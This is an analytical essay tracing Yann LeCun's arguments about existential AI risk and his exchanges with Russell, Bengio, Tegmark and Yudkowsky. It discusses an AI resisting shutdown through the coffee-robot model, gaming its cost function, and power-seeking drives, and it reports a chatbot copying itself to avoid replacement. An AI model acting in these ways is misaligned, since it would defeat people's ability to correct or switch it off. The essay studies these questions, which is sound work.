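In this argument from conjunction, each extra thing that must go wrong makes the disaster less likely. If a catastrophe needs five independent mistakes and each has one chance in ten, its probability is one in 100,000. But the mistakes may not be independent. A company racing a competitor may skimp on the brakes, the off switch and the testing together, and then the probability could be not far below one in ten. The figure also depends on how many mistakes a catastrophe needs. People who worry about badly specified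 goals think one serious omission in the objective may be enough, because a capable system would work around the other protections.

The second part describes how people could stop a malevolent AI. LeCun wrote that engineers are already good at building machines that outdo people at a single task, such as a $30 toy that plays chess, but do not know how to build a general intelligence. He argued that taking over the world would require a general intelligence that somebody had designed to be malevolent and unstoppable. If anyone built one, he wrote, others could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. He ended with "Checkmate" after arguing that the narrow system would win, given equal computing resources, because the evil one would have to spend some of its effort on conquering the world.

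The plan has some merit, since specialists usually beat generalists in the specialist's own field. But chess has fixed rules, and a chess program's opponent can't win by persuading the owner to shut the program down. A general intelligence could do something like that, so destroying one is hardly a narrow task. The assumption of equal resources is also doubtful if the rogue system has had a head start in acquiring hardware. And a machine built only to destroy another has one objective and no regard for anything else, which is the fault in the traffic light example. Erfan Noury, a reader of Muehlhauser's site, made a related point in a comment, that a narrow AI could itself be a great threat and would be easier to build.

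Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, assumed the tags applied only to the rescue plan and replied to the rest. He thought LeCun was probably right about the few decades, but he and Bostrom had been saying so all along, and LeCun wrote as though he were disagreeing with someone. Muehlhauser also knew of nobody concerned about malevolent AI. The concern in *Superintelligence* was about instrumental convergence, and any harm to people would be incidental. He then quoted Russell's passage on objectives that leave out some of the variables.

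The first reply is right about the specialists, and it shows that "a few decades" is no argument against preparing. In LeCun's defence, he was writing on Facebook for a public that mostly knew the subject from films and headlines. The second reply is a little too strong. Musk had talked of a demon, and the AI researcher Richard Sutton, whom Slate Star Codex counts among the worried experts, had told a Future of Life Institute conference that "superintelligent slaves" would become "superintelligent adversaries". So LeCun did not invent the fear of hostile machines, but he mocked this weaker version of the fear when the stronger one was easy to find in print.

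### The same plan without the joke

LeCun answered questions on Quora on 28 July 2016 (KDnuggets, *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview*, 2016). He repeated the rescue plan that Muehlhauser had treated as a joke, this time with no tags around it. City A.M.'s *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity* reported his argument that if someone did build a dangerous AI, others could build a second one to destroy it. He said the second would win if both had equal computing resources, and compared it to a tiger, a shark or a virus killing a more intelligent human.

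LeCun's virus example shows that a simple specialist can defeat a more intelligent general system, but it suits his purpose poorly because a virus also kills without intelligence or any wish to kill. The rest of his Quora answer leaves out this possibility of harm without malevolence. He argued there that people wrongly assume intelligent machines will want power because the only intelligence they know is human. In his view, only "certain humans" have the will to dominate, and a machine would be violent or jealous only if its builders made it so.

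He also described his disagreement more exactly than before. He said an existential threat was not impossible, but people "would have to be very stupid to let that happen", whereas others claimed that people would have to be very smart to prevent it. The two sides could agree on the date and the physics and still differ about how much care is enough. LeCun thought ordinary competence would be enough, because anyone clever enough to build a superhuman machine would probably not be stupid enough to give it infinite power. This argument does not address whether a capable system could acquire power that nobody gave it.

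In one other Quora answer, LeCun said there was a lot of hype around AI, but this time he added that deep learning had produced a real industry that made money. In another, he said that leading-edge research cannot be done in secret, because work that nobody can publish is "at best" technology development. Seven years later he made the same distinction when he criticized OpenAI.

### Journalists' questions in 2017

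The 2017 interviews are shorter and milder than the Facebook post. In *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (The Wall Street Journal, 6 April), Castellanos (2017) reported that LeCun thought researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence and "certainly far from superhuman AI".

In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, the interviewer challenged an argument LeCun had just made to a conference audience, that computers would not take over the world since they would not have human failings such as greed. The interviewer described a hedge fund's trading program whose only instruction is to maximise returns. In this hypothetical, the program finds that the best way is to buy a large stock of food and destroy the rest of the world's supply. It has no greed or malice, and its programmer never foresaw the plan.

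LeCun replied that society has "a lot of checks and balances" to keep evil from gaining infinite power. He said that most companies work for neither good nor evil and only maximise profits, and that laws stop them from wrecking the economy. "It will be the same thing for AI," he said. He added that learning to build safe systems would take time, as it had with aeroplanes. The aim would be reliability, he said, since the machines were not going to take over the world.

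Unlike most of what he said in these years, this argument does address a badly specified goal. He no longer relies on the machine having good motives, but on law and institutions to restrain it. That is a good answer for the trading programs of 2017, since regulators and rival traders would notice anyone buying up the world's wheat. It is a weaker answer for more capable machines. Checks and balances restrain companies because regulators are about as clever as the people they regulate, and because companies' plans move at human speed. By definition, neither is true of a superintelligence. The comparison with aeroplanes, which he made again to Ng in 2023, also assumes that the world survives the early accidents.

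Gizmodo mocked the answer the next day. Its writer suggested that LeCun had been in a coma for eighteen months, because checks and balances were under strain around the world and the American government was dismantling agencies that protect the public. The writer also pointed out that harming people is sometimes profitable. The joke has a point, but it concerns the politics of the moment, and LeCun could fairly reply that weak institutions should be repaired. Gizmodo did not raise the more serious objection that superhuman systems might outwit healthy institutions too.

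He did want people to act on other problems with AI. He told Axios that automation tends to concentrate wealth and that many politicians refused to face the question. He also mentioned the Partnership on AI, a forum he had helped to found, where companies such as Google and Facebook met groups like the American Civil Liberties Union to discuss how to deploy AI in ways that are "safe and unbiased". The forum is the closest thing to the ethics panels in his 2015 statement, but he had proposed those because of an unlikely uprising, whereas he described the forum as dealing with systems that companies were already deploying.

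In an interview with The Verge later that year, summarised in The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*, LeCun complained of "complete misrepresentation" in the press. He said every article about AI used to carry a picture of the Terminator, and he was glad to see fewer such pictures. He called teaching a machine to master the board game Go "completely separate" from making intelligent robots that run around the streets, and said that in general intelligence "we're not even close to a rat". He granted that AI carried "real dangers", but saw none in the immediate or even medium term.

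### A thin record from 2018 to 2021

Few statements by LeCun on existential risk from the next four years are easy to find. He used social media heavily, so he may have said more than others reported or saved. The quarrel over AI danger that newspapers covered in June 2018 was between his employer and Musk, as in The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). The main document of the period is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay published in Scientific American in September 2019. Its subtitle repeats the Quora argument in evolutionary terms: AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct to make it want to dominate.

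### What changed before 2022

LeCun was ridiculing the fear of an AI takeover more than six years before ChatGPT's release. His estimates of timing changed little, from "very, very far" in 2014 to "another few decades" in 2016 and "decades" in 2017. But in 2016, a few decades was the earliest he thought any risk could arise. By April 2023, when he told Ng that machines would surely equal people within the next few decades, it was roughly the latest he expected them to do so.

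His reason for not worrying changed more. In 2014 he thought the danger was far away, and he spoke as if it would come once machines were intelligent enough. By July 2016 distance mattered less to his argument, and he held that even superhuman machines would be safe unless their builders were very stupid. The first view gives people a reason to prepare before the danger arrives, while the second implies that ordinary good engineering is enough, with little need for special precautions against an uprising.

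LeCun did not repeat his call for such precautions in any of these interviews or posts after early 2015, though in January 2017 he very probably signed the Asilomar Principles, which call for planning for existential risks. He may have stopped raising the idea without withdrawing it. Journalists in 2017 mostly asked him whether robots would take over the world, and he could say no without mentioning ethics panels.

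## Debates and essays in which he gave his reasons

Reporters seldom pressed LeCun twice on the same point, but opponents who had studied the question did, and he had to explain how a safe machine would work when he wrote at length. In 2017 he apparently argued that nobody could yet design controls for human-level AI. In 2022 he published a design that included them.

### Tegmark at Pioneer Works, 2017

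LeCun and Tegmark met on stage in 2017 at Pioneer Works, an arts and science centre in Brooklyn. In *Scientific Controversies No. 12*, Pioneer Works advertised the question as whether humanity would begin the era of artificial intelligence "at the peril of our own species". The host, the astrophysicist Janna Levin, said in the Simons Foundation's *Embracing the Difficult* (2017) that her series "is not a debate" and that her guests prepare nothing, so the two men's arguments that evening were unrehearsed.

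LeCun reportedly said it was premature to research controls for a machine whose form nobody knew. The centre's digest, *5 Takeaways*, supports this only indirectly. In it, Ananthaswamy wrote that some scientists want to start planning for AGI now and others would wait until they know what it will look like, but he did not say which guest held which view. Tegmark had helped found an institute to start such planning, so the argument for waiting was almost certainly LeCun's. LeCun made the same argument to Ng six years later.

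Tegmark's answer to this argument is what he calls safety engineering, which he sets out in *Life 3.0*. People learned to live with fire and cars by trial and error, and invented the fire extinguisher and the seatbelt after the accidents. He argues that this method is no longer acceptable when a single accident can do enough damage, as with nuclear weapons, and that the more powerful a technology is, the more of the safety work has to be done in advance. He has also pointed out that nobody calls NASA's engineers alarmist for going through everything that could go wrong with a Moon mission before launching it.

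The NASA example is weaker than it looks, because the engineers had a rocket and could list the ways it might fail. LeCun complained that nobody had the equivalent for AGI. But some questions about control don't depend on the design. Even without knowing how a machine works inside, one can ask whether it would let people switch it off if it were pursuing a goal. LeCun's next and best-documented argument was about how much follows just from the fact that a machine pursues a goal.

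### Horns, elephants and the wish to dominate

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published the essay *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. Their central claim was that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together among primates. They argued that intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws, which helps an animal get what it wants but "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". In their view, AI systems, which never had to evolve, will serve whatever goals people set for them.

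LeCun and Zador used animals to argue that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans are highly intelligent and live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Male elephants do fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate.

The animals do show that an intelligent creature need not be domineering, which is enough to refute the claim that intelligence alone makes a machine hostile. The male elephants are a weaker example, because by LeCun and Zador's own account they fight for dominance to get something else they want, and that is roughly the pattern people worry about in machines. The parallel is loose, since elephants inherit this behaviour rather than work it out. LeCun and Zador defined intelligence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills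 "in pursuit of a goal", but said little about what happens when the goal is bad. They cited Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, as a recognition that people can choose a machine's goals, though many of Asimov's stories are about his laws producing results that nobody intended.

LeCun and Zador took other dangers seriously. They thought armies would almost certainly weaponize AI, expected it to displace many workers, and allowed for "unknown unknowns". They could imagine superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, but under human command.

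### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the essay on his Facebook page on 26 September 2019. A reader named Elliot Olds raised instrumental convergence, giving the example of a program that resists being shut down because its goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Olds said he had never seen LeCun address this directly. Russell and Bengio then joined in. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the discussion.

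In a 2017 interview with Vanity Fair, which LeCun pasted into the thread, Russell had called LeCun's view of self-preservation "simply and mathematically false", since a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Russell now supported this claim with a toy Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the robot's best policy is to press the button, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

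Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and *p* is the probability that the human switches the robot off before it gets there. If the robot leaves the human alone, it can expect 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, it gets 1, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero. If pressing carries a penalty of *c*, the robot gets 1 − *c* and should press only if *c* is smaller than *p*.

Most of the argument in the thread was in effect about the size of *c*, or how much the robot would lose by harming people. Russell set it at zero because he only wanted to show that a robot can act dangerously without having dangerous emotions. Zador thought it would be high in the real world, where people would retaliate against a murderous robot or build protector robots to stop it. LeCun thought the designers would make it high by writing a penalty for harming people into the robot's objective. If the chance of a shutdown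 is one in a hundred, any penalty worth more than a hundredth of a cup of coffee is enough to deter the robot.

This result favours LeCun within the toy model, but a penalty covers only the acts its designers thought of. Zador himself suggested that a sufficiently powerful robot could leave people unharmed and put an impenetrable force field round its off switch. A penalty for injuring people would not apply to that plan, so *c* would again be zero. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to start selling before they have finished.

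LeCun's own reply to Russell was a list of protections:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Competent builders would include a way to add new terms later, as education and law do for people.
4. Physics limits even a superintelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to physical attack.
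5. A second machine built only to neutralise the rogue one would win, given similar computing resources.

He had been making the last of these points since his Facebook joke of 2016. The first holds for fetching coffee, but Olds had asked about goals like trading shares, where the task never ends. Adding terms to the objective later is the most important protection, because it lets people correct mistakes in all the others. It is also the one that instrumental convergence threatens, because a system has as much reason to resist a change to its objective as to resist a shutdown.

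Bengio said that future systems might surpass people in ways that could foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could then build equally powerful systems to set those objectives. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network that trains another by judging its output. Bengio, whose laboratory had invented GANs, replied that such judges tend to be biased and that a network trained against a fixed judge settles on a single kind of output the judge happens to rate highly, and LeCun did not return to the point.

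### What Facebook's own objective showed

As an example of how people correct objectives, LeCun wrote that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own case, because LeCun had said one would have to be extremely stupid to put the wrong objective into a very powerful machine, and Facebook had put the wrong objective into a platform used by billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable, since the company had dealt with the bad side effects after they emerged.

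The example partly supports both men. It shows that able engineers do choose bad objectives, which weakens LeCun's assumption that builders would not be stupid. It also shows that engineers can replace a bad objective when the system does nothing to stop them. A program that ranks posts cannot plan to resist changes, so Facebook's success is weak evidence about a machine that could.

Bengio tried to state the disagreement fairly and took a position between LeCun and Russell. He agreed with LeCun that engineers have far more control over a machine's objective than society has over a person's, and that the Terminator was the wrong picture. He agreed with Russell that nobody had solved the problem of getting machines to share human values, but thought it reasonable to hope that someone would. Perhaps, he wrote, LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of solving it, and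 Russell was not. The figure was Bengio's guess, and LeCun neither accepted nor rejected it. If it is right, the 0.1 per cent chance of failure would justify a good deal of research even on LeCun's view.

Bengio also worried that a greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system on purpose, however well others had designed theirs, a risk neither side had said much about. He concluded that no person, company or machine should have too much power, and that it was not too early to start work on the problem. LeCun thought they would all be arguing about the sex of angels until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous machine.

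Each side left some of the other's arguments unanswered. LeCun had written that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change, which he blamed on companies that pursued profit and outwitted everybody else. LeCun never replied to that or to Bengio's last comment, that as agents grow more powerful, their misalignment does more damage and leaves less time to react. Russell never showed that the real world, where attacking people is risky, has anything like the free button in his toy model. He called the idea of defensive machines terrifying without explaining why they would fail, though Bengio offered a reason, that they would carry weapons and might have bad objectives too. Russell also didn't answer LeCun's observation that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous, because engineers trained it in advance and it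 then did its task without using any objective.

Near the end, LeCun tried to say exactly where they differed. He accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update objectives. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system that had a bad objective, could not be modified, and was powerful enough to threaten humanity. This describes the dispute much better than his 2016 post about evil AI did, and he concedes that badly specified goals are a real engineering problem.

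### The 2022 design

In the thread, LeCun had said that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine driven by an objective. He sketched one in June 2022 in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). He started from the fact that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, while self-driving systems need enormous amounts of data and practice. He thought people learn faster because they have a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of their own actions. A new driver does not have to skid off the road many times to learn that taking a bend too fast ends badly.

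A machine built to this design would choose an action as follows:

1. The perception module turns signals from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the present state of the world.
2. The actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow from them.
4. The cost module gives the predicted states a score, a single number that LeCun calls energy and describes as the machine's discomfort.
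5. The actor works out which changes to its actions would lower the score, and adjusts the sequence until it finds the best one.
6. The machine carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts again from what it now perceives.

The fifth step is possible because every module is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in its input alters its output. The actor can use this information to trace the discomfort back through the predicted events to the actions that caused them. The cycle is also supported by a short-term memory, which stores states and their costs, and a configurator, which adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

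The cost has two parts. The intrinsic cost (IC) measures immediate discomfort, and the machine's designers fix it in advance. The trainable critic (TC) learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The energy of a state *s* is C(*s*) = IC(*s*) + TC(*s*), and the machine acts to keep it low over time.

Suppose a household robot has to carry a pan of boiling water to the sink and a child is sitting on the direct route. The direct route might get 1 penalty point for time and 50 for the danger to the child, and the way round the table 3 for time and none for danger. The robot predicts both outcomes, compares the totals of 51 and 3, and goes round the table. It can do this without first having an accident.

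Safety in this scheme depends on the intrinsic cost. Meta AI's February 2022 preview, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, lists the "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the things that would cause immediate discomfort. The machine cannot alter the intrinsic cost through learning, and the critic can learn only to predict it. This is a sensible place for a safeguard because a machine has no reason to bypass part of its own objective.

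The penalty is hard to write. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply posted online, grants that the design might lead to a controllable and kind machine, but only if somebody first solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggested, for example, that the machine could feel good "when perceiving joy in nearby humans", which would motivate empathy. Such a machine could minimise its discomfort by making people happy, but also by giving them drugs, keeping unhappy people out of the room or pointing its camera at a film of a party. Engineers can add a penalty for each of these, but that leads back to Mallah's list of caveats.

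A second, less obvious problem is that the intrinsic cost is fixed, but the perception module that supplies its input keeps learning. If the cost depends on an internal signal that represents a smiling face, and further training changes what that signal represents, the safeguard will stop working. LeCun could have the cost take its input from a part of the system that no longer learns, but that part's perception would become outdated as the world changed.

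Other terms in a sum can also outweigh a cost. If the danger to the child in the example counted for 1 instead of 50, the robot would take the direct route. The weights are not entirely fixed, because the configurator can adjust the intrinsic cost to suit the task. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* notes that LeCun proposed keeping these adjustments simple, so that people could predict and control the machine, and that he wanted cost terms to act as safety guardrails. He did not specify what those terms would be or how the configurator would learn to adjust them.

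The 2022 design is also in tension with the 2019 essay, in which LeCun and Zador argued that machines lack a survival instinct because they never evolved one. Meta's preview of the design lists damage to the machine as a source of discomfort, and in the paper LeCun suggests rewarding the machine for having a full supply of energy and for influencing the state of the world. These drives are sensible for a robot that has to work all day without falling, but they are also a modest form of self-preservation and power-seeking, built in by the designers. LeCun never claimed that nobody could build in such drives, and other cost terms might keep them in check. But he can no longer reassure people by arguing that machines will not have them.

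LeCun wrote the paper mainly to explain how machines might become more capable, and only later began to present the design as an answer to fears about safety. He also changed its name. In slides for a talk on 1 April 2022, he headed the diagram "Modular Architecture for Autonomous AI" (LeCun, 2022). By 21 July 2023, his slides showed nearly the same diagram as an architecture for "Objective-Driven AI" (LeCun, 2023). The new name is more reassuring because it suggests a machine that does what it is told to do.

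### The Munk Debate

The public argument about extinction had become intense between those two sets of slides, and LeCun had clashed with Yudkowsky online. On 22 June 2023 he took part in the Munk Debate in Toronto, where the audience votes before and after the debate. The Hub, which published interviews with the four speakers, gave the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it.

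Bengio and Tegmark argued that machines more capable than people might be only years or a couple of decades away, that nobody knew how to control them, and that some people would misuse them in any case. The motion's wording helped them, since something can pose a threat without being likely to happen. Mitchell answered that talk of extinction was speculation without evidence and that people had overestimated AI before. LeCun said that existing language models understood too little about the world to be dangerous in this way. He said that later systems would plan their actions to meet objectives, within guardrails, and that engineers would gradually make them safe, as they had done with jet aircraft.

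LeCun and Mitchell were on the same side for different reasons. In 2019 LeCun had accepted that a coffee robot without safeguards could be dangerous, but he relied on its builders to include them. Mitchell rejects the premise that it could be dangerous. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), she said that a person sent for a cup of coffee does not start accumulating all the resources in the world, and that the argument from instrumental goals rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. If she is right, LeCun's safeguards protect against very little, but if he is right that they are necessary, a person fetching coffee is a poor guide to how a machine without a person's other concerns would behave.

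In the same article, Hinton stood by Russell's argument that any intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. He had told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it was due for replacement. Quanta's writer found that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to reach its goal "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. This is very close to the objective without safeguards that LeCun said only a fool would write. It is somewhat reassuring that the chatbot needed the instruction, but people far less careful than safety researchers could type the same few sentences.

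Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it. Afterwards the split was 64 to 36. LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules because they had gained ground, but nearly two thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. A three-point shift is too small to show much about which arguments worked.

Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* objected that LeCun was asking the public to trust him about safety, when other experts had been absolutely confident in their inventions until those inventions killed people. This is a fair criticism of the argument that competent builders will make AI safe. LeCun usually replies that aircraft became safe anyway because people corrected such mistakes, an argument Tegmark had already answered in 2017.

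### Submission and empathy

In August 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like a mother's instinct towards her child, because a baby's control over its mother was the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. He argued that AI systems should be able to act only to fulfil the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails, with submission to humans and empathy as the two main ones. He also wanted many simpler, lower-level rules, such as not running people over. He compared these guardrails to the drives evolution has given animals.

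Hinton's idea is less like LeCun's than LeCun suggested. LeCun wanted machines that would remain under orders, while Hinton was thinking of machines that would care for people even when people could no longer control them, as a mother looks after a baby without obeying it.

Submission does address the off switch, which earlier versions of the design had not singled out. A machine whose discomfort rises when it resists a human instruction has a reason to let people switch it off, and in the coffee example that would make *c* large for the force field as well as for the button. But an engineer still has to define submission correctly, including which humans the robot should obey when two of them disagree, and whether it may talk its owner out of an order that would cause it discomfort. A machine that obeys everyone will also obey a thief. LeCun presumably meant empathy to prevent that, but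 then somebody must decide when empathy overrules submission, so that the machine refuses the thief and still remains under human control.

LeCun can answer, as he told Russell in 2019, that laws raise the same difficulties and societies manage with imperfect ones. The comparison works best if people can keep revising the guardrails, as they revise laws. He called the intrinsic cost "immutable", meaning that the machine's own learning could not alter it, but a programmer who has the files can. Developers could therefore repair a bad guardrail, but with open weights, which LeCun favours, anyone who downloads the system could also remove the guardrails.

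### The reasons he kept and the reasons he added

Throughout these years, LeCun argued that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate, and that people able to build a superintelligent machine would not be foolish enough to build it without safeguards. He was already making both arguments on Quora in 2016. Russell and Bengio did not persuade him to drop either, but they got him to explain what safeguards he had in mind. From 2022, his case depended on a particular AI design as well as on the good sense of engineers.

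In the 2019 essay, a machine is harmless unless somebody gives it ambition, whereas the 2025 proposal relies on people adding submission and empathy to make it safe. The two positions are compatible, and the list of safeguards in the Facebook thread already pointed towards the second. But if safety has to be added, people can add it badly, so it is worth researching how to add it well before anyone needs the result, which is roughly what Russell had been asking for.

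His argument that it was too early to work on controls held up worst. It was plausible in 2017, when he had no design to offer. But in April 2023, ten months after publishing his own outline of a human-level AI, he repeated the argument to Ng, saying that nobody had a blueprint for one. He could fairly say that an outline is not a blueprint. According to Meta's preview, nobody had yet worked out how to train the configurator or the critic, and training the world model was perhaps the main challenge of the coming decades. Still, the outline was detailed enough for readers to find faults in its safeguards within months, and he had told Tegmark that this kind of work would have to wait.

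## Interviews and posts from late 2022 to 2024

LeCun's angriest public quarrel of 2022 was over Galactica, not extinction. Meta released Galactica, a set of language models trained on 48 million scientific articles, on 15 November and opened a public demonstration online. As Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) recount in *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, the company wanted "a single neural network for powering scientific tasks", including summarising papers. Users found that it wrote fluent nonsense. Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, feared it would lead to scientific papers that looked authoritative but were wrong. The developers took the demonstration down on 17 November, though researchers could still request the models.

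Vice printed LeCun's tweet about the withdrawal of Galactica: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" A statistics blog at Columbia University responded with *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022). In a calmer defence, reported in The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), he said that Galactica was a demo and no replacement for thinking, and compared it to a car's driving assistant. According to Ng's newsletter, *Artists Rebel Against AI, One Weird Trick Beats Go Model*, he also argued that people had largely not misused language models in the ways others feared.

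Five months later he told Ng that if a small trial of a product revealed real harm, its makers should stop deploying it. Meta had done much the same with Galactica, and he resented it, presumably because he did not count embarrassing answers as harm. His rule works only when people agree on what counts as harm, which they did not in this minor case.

### ChatGPT and "criti-hype"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It also made things up, but it was an enormous success. In January 2023 LeCun told viewers of an online discussion that "in terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative". Futurism reported that he also called it "well put together". His remark was narrower than the headlines suggested. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’*, thought that one headline read like sour grapes but that the story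 under it was milder. However, NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary,'* also quotes LeCun, who worked for Meta, as saying that OpenAI was not particularly advanced compared with other laboratories.

On 22 January 2023, LeCun wrote in a tweet reproduced by Digital Trends that language models were still making things up. He said this was fine in a writing assistant but made them poor at answering questions or searching, and that training them on people's ratings of their answers only reduced the most frequent mistakes. By that standard, language models were poorly suited to much of what Meta had promised for Galactica, such as organizing scientific information, though LeCun had defended Galactica two months earlier.

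Marcus, who had been quarrelling with LeCun for years, wrote in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that LeCun "began to channel Marcus" once ChatGPT had succeeded where Galactica failed. LeCun's doubts about language models can't have come from envy of a rival, since he had published his design for a different kind of machine in June 2022, before either product came out. Envy may have sharpened his tone, however.

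In February LeCun (2023) praised on Twitter the paper that had coined the word "criti-hype", for critical writing that exaggerates the dangers of a new technology and so feeds on its promoters' hype. He had complained about hype since 2013, but until then about people who promised too much. The word let him make the same complaint about people who feared too much. It was useful in the argument about extinction that followed, though it applies only to people who have exaggerated the danger, and whether they had was the point in dispute.

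### Corporate law and the sex of angels

In April, a few weeks after the pause letter, LeCun and Yudkowsky argued on Twitter over whether machines smarter than people would threaten humanity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who sides with Yudkowsky, saved the exchange and added commentary. LeCun's main evidence that people could control such machines was corporate law. He argued that companies can do far more than any single person, yet societies keep them more or less in order with rules. He had given the same answer in 2017 when asked about a hedge fund's trading program.

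Yudkowsky doubted that a company is superhuman in the relevant way. It was not clear to him that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every dimension. He cited Garry Kasparov's chess win against a huge team of opponents who chose their moves together. One of Mowshowitz's readers replied that most economic work is less like a single chess game than like an army, which does get stronger with more people. Both points seem right, and together they limit what LeCun can conclude from the example of companies, because people have experience regulating organisations that are strong because of their size, but not one that thinks better than all of its regulators.

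Mowshowitz, who called the argument "Obvious Nonsense", passed on an objection from the writer Daniel Eth that the East India Company, one of the first large corporations, raised armies and took over a good part of the world's population. The British state did bring it under control in 1858, about a century after the company had conquered Bengal. A defender of LeCun can say that the law caught up, but few people would want to wait that long again.

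Mowshowitz also summarised LeCun as claiming that superintelligent machines would pose zero risk, which overstated LeCun's position. LeCun did call the "hard takeoff" scenario "utterly impossible", but he wrote that the wider problem of AI alignment, the task of making machines do what people intend, would be "manageable & less difficult than many have claimed". Early in May he added that nobody was unconcerned, and that superhuman AI would bring a risk worth its benefits, "like driving, flying, or paying online". This comparison implies that he thought the risk was ordinary. However, drivers and airline passengers can accept a risk for themselves, and a road accident does not kill people who stayed at home, so the comparison assumes that the worst case is limited.

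In his best-known post that week, LeCun told Tegmark that "until we have a semi credible design, we are discussing the sex of angels". Yudkowsky also replied to the post. LeCun had used the same expression against Russell and Bengio in 2019, so it does not show that ChatGPT changed his mind. He then made a newer argument, that the worst that could happen was that people would not figure out a good way to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them.

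LeCun's argument holds only if developers can tell that they have failed, and if every one of them then stops. Another reader of Mowshowitz's post thought the real disagreement was over how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would give up a project. LeCun's case about timing depends entirely on that warning. If a dangerous machine is recognizably dangerous while it is still weak, waiting for a design does little harm. If it behaves well until it is strong, the only safe period for research will have passed by the time anyone sees the danger.

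In another post from these weeks he called it "preposterous" that intelligent systems would inevitably want to dominate humans or would "destroy humanity through negligence", writing that "they would have to be specifically designed to do so". The word "inevitably" makes the first claim easy to defend, since most worried experts consider disaster possible rather than certain. The claim about negligence is much weaker, because designers can cause harm just by leaving something out, as in the traffic lights example. LeCun had conceded to Russell in 2019 that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a fixed objective, but he left this out of the post.

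LeCun also criticized Yudkowsky personally, accusing him of frightening teenagers. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun worked for Facebook, which he said had contributed to a good deal of teenage depression. LeCun wrote that scientists learn not to delude themselves by getting their research past an adviser and their papers through peer review. That criticism could apply to Yudkowsky, who has no degree, but not to Russell or Bengio. In early May, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who signs as jai quoted LeCun as referring to "professional scaremongers" and saying that the people terrified of AGI "are rarely the people who actually build AI models". The post gives the first phrase without the sentence around it and says LeCun applied it to anyone who warned of severe and imminent risk. LeCun may have meant a smaller group, such as people who make their living from the subject.

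### What Hinton and Bengio believed

The views of Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, bear on the claim that the people frightened of AI are rarely the ones who build it. LeCun discussed their views on Facebook in April with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI. LeCun thought that neither man believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability".

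Aaronson answered by citing Bengio's and Hinton's own statements. Bengio had signed the pause letter and had written that not even the leading experts could be certain that such tools would not be "catastrophic to society". Hinton had said in a widely shared video that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun replied that Bengio was worried about disruption to political, economic and environmental systems. He wrote that he did not want to speak for Bengio but doubted that Bengio feared a "Yuddite-style" sudden takeover. "Yuddite" is a pun on Yudkowsky's name and "Luddite".

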